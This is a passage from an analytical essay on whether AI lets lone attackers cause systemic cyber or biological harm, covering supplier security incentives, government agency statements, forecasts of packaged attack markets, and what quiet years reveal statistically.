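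Small suppliers also have too little reason to spend money on security. Suppose a supplier has a 1% chance each year of a breach that would cost it $100,000 and its customers $10 million. Preventing the breach is worth only $1,000 a year to the supplier but $101,000 to everyone together. The gap is largest when a breach would do the most harm to others, so the suppliers that others depend on most may be seriously underprotected.

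Obscurity used to give such organisations some protection. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) argues that AI makes it efficient to attack niche systems that attackers once ignored because they took too much manual work. It recommends that defenders build their own attacking agents and test systems with them before criminals do. That could help a small supplier if somebody else did the testing, but the supplier would still have to fix whatever the agents found. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that tools for finding flaws may also help attackers, and that how to keep the balance in favour of defence is an open question.

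### Who believes what, and what might change their minds

Amodei accepts most of the argument from numbers, mainly for biology. He thinks an attack is unlikely to come as soon as one becomes widely possible, but that the risk is serious across millions of people and several years. He is more hopeful about hacking, where defence might keep up if people invest in it. He treats measured uplift as evidence. Tests in 2025 suggested that models might double or triple the chance of success in several areas related to biological weapons, and his company, Anthropic, strengthened its safeguards in response. Anthropic sells both the models and the safeguards, which is a reason for some caution about his views, though he also advocates rules that would bind the company.

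Government agencies agree that access is widening. In June 2026 the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, said that AI "lowers barriers for malicious actors", as New Zealand's NCSC reported in *Leaders of Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Call to Action* (2026). The NSA's version of the statement (2026) also says that AI will improve defence over time. Richard Horne, head of the British agency, told a conference that AI could be "a net positive for cyber defence", according to ADS's *UK urged to take AI cyber threats seriously*.

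British officials, however, are mostly worried about other countries. Horne said that Britain was handling four nationally significant incidents a week and that hostile governments were now behind most of them, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency handling four major incidents a week* (2026). This shows that lone attackers aren't currently the main source of serious incidents, but it doesn't refute an argument about rare individuals.

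Some researchers reject the fourth premise in its simple form. *Agentic AI and the Industrialization of Cyber Offense* (2026) argues that not every small criminal will become an advanced hacker. It predicts that specialists will package AI capabilities and sell them to people who couldn't build them. Hughes and colleagues found little sign of such a trade on criminal forums. A busy market in packaged attacks would be evidence for the forecast and against their view. Free programs such as Cairn are already a partial substitute for these paid packages.

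Sceptics see the lack of a disaster as evidence that dangerous people are few or incompetent. Mowshowitz complains that people relax each time nothing happens, and that nobody will know AI has gone too far until afterwards. A short quiet period does prove little. The chance of five years without a systemic disaster would be 61% if lone attackers caused one every ten years on average, and 95% if they caused one every hundred years. Five quiet years would therefore favour the lower rate by only about 1.6 to 1.

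Failed attempts would be more informative, because there should be many more of them. AI companies can see some of these attempts in their records, and whether the user wanted money or damage. A count of unskilled users who tried to disable a shared service, and how far they got, would narrow the estimates of both unknown shares. No company appears to have published such a count.
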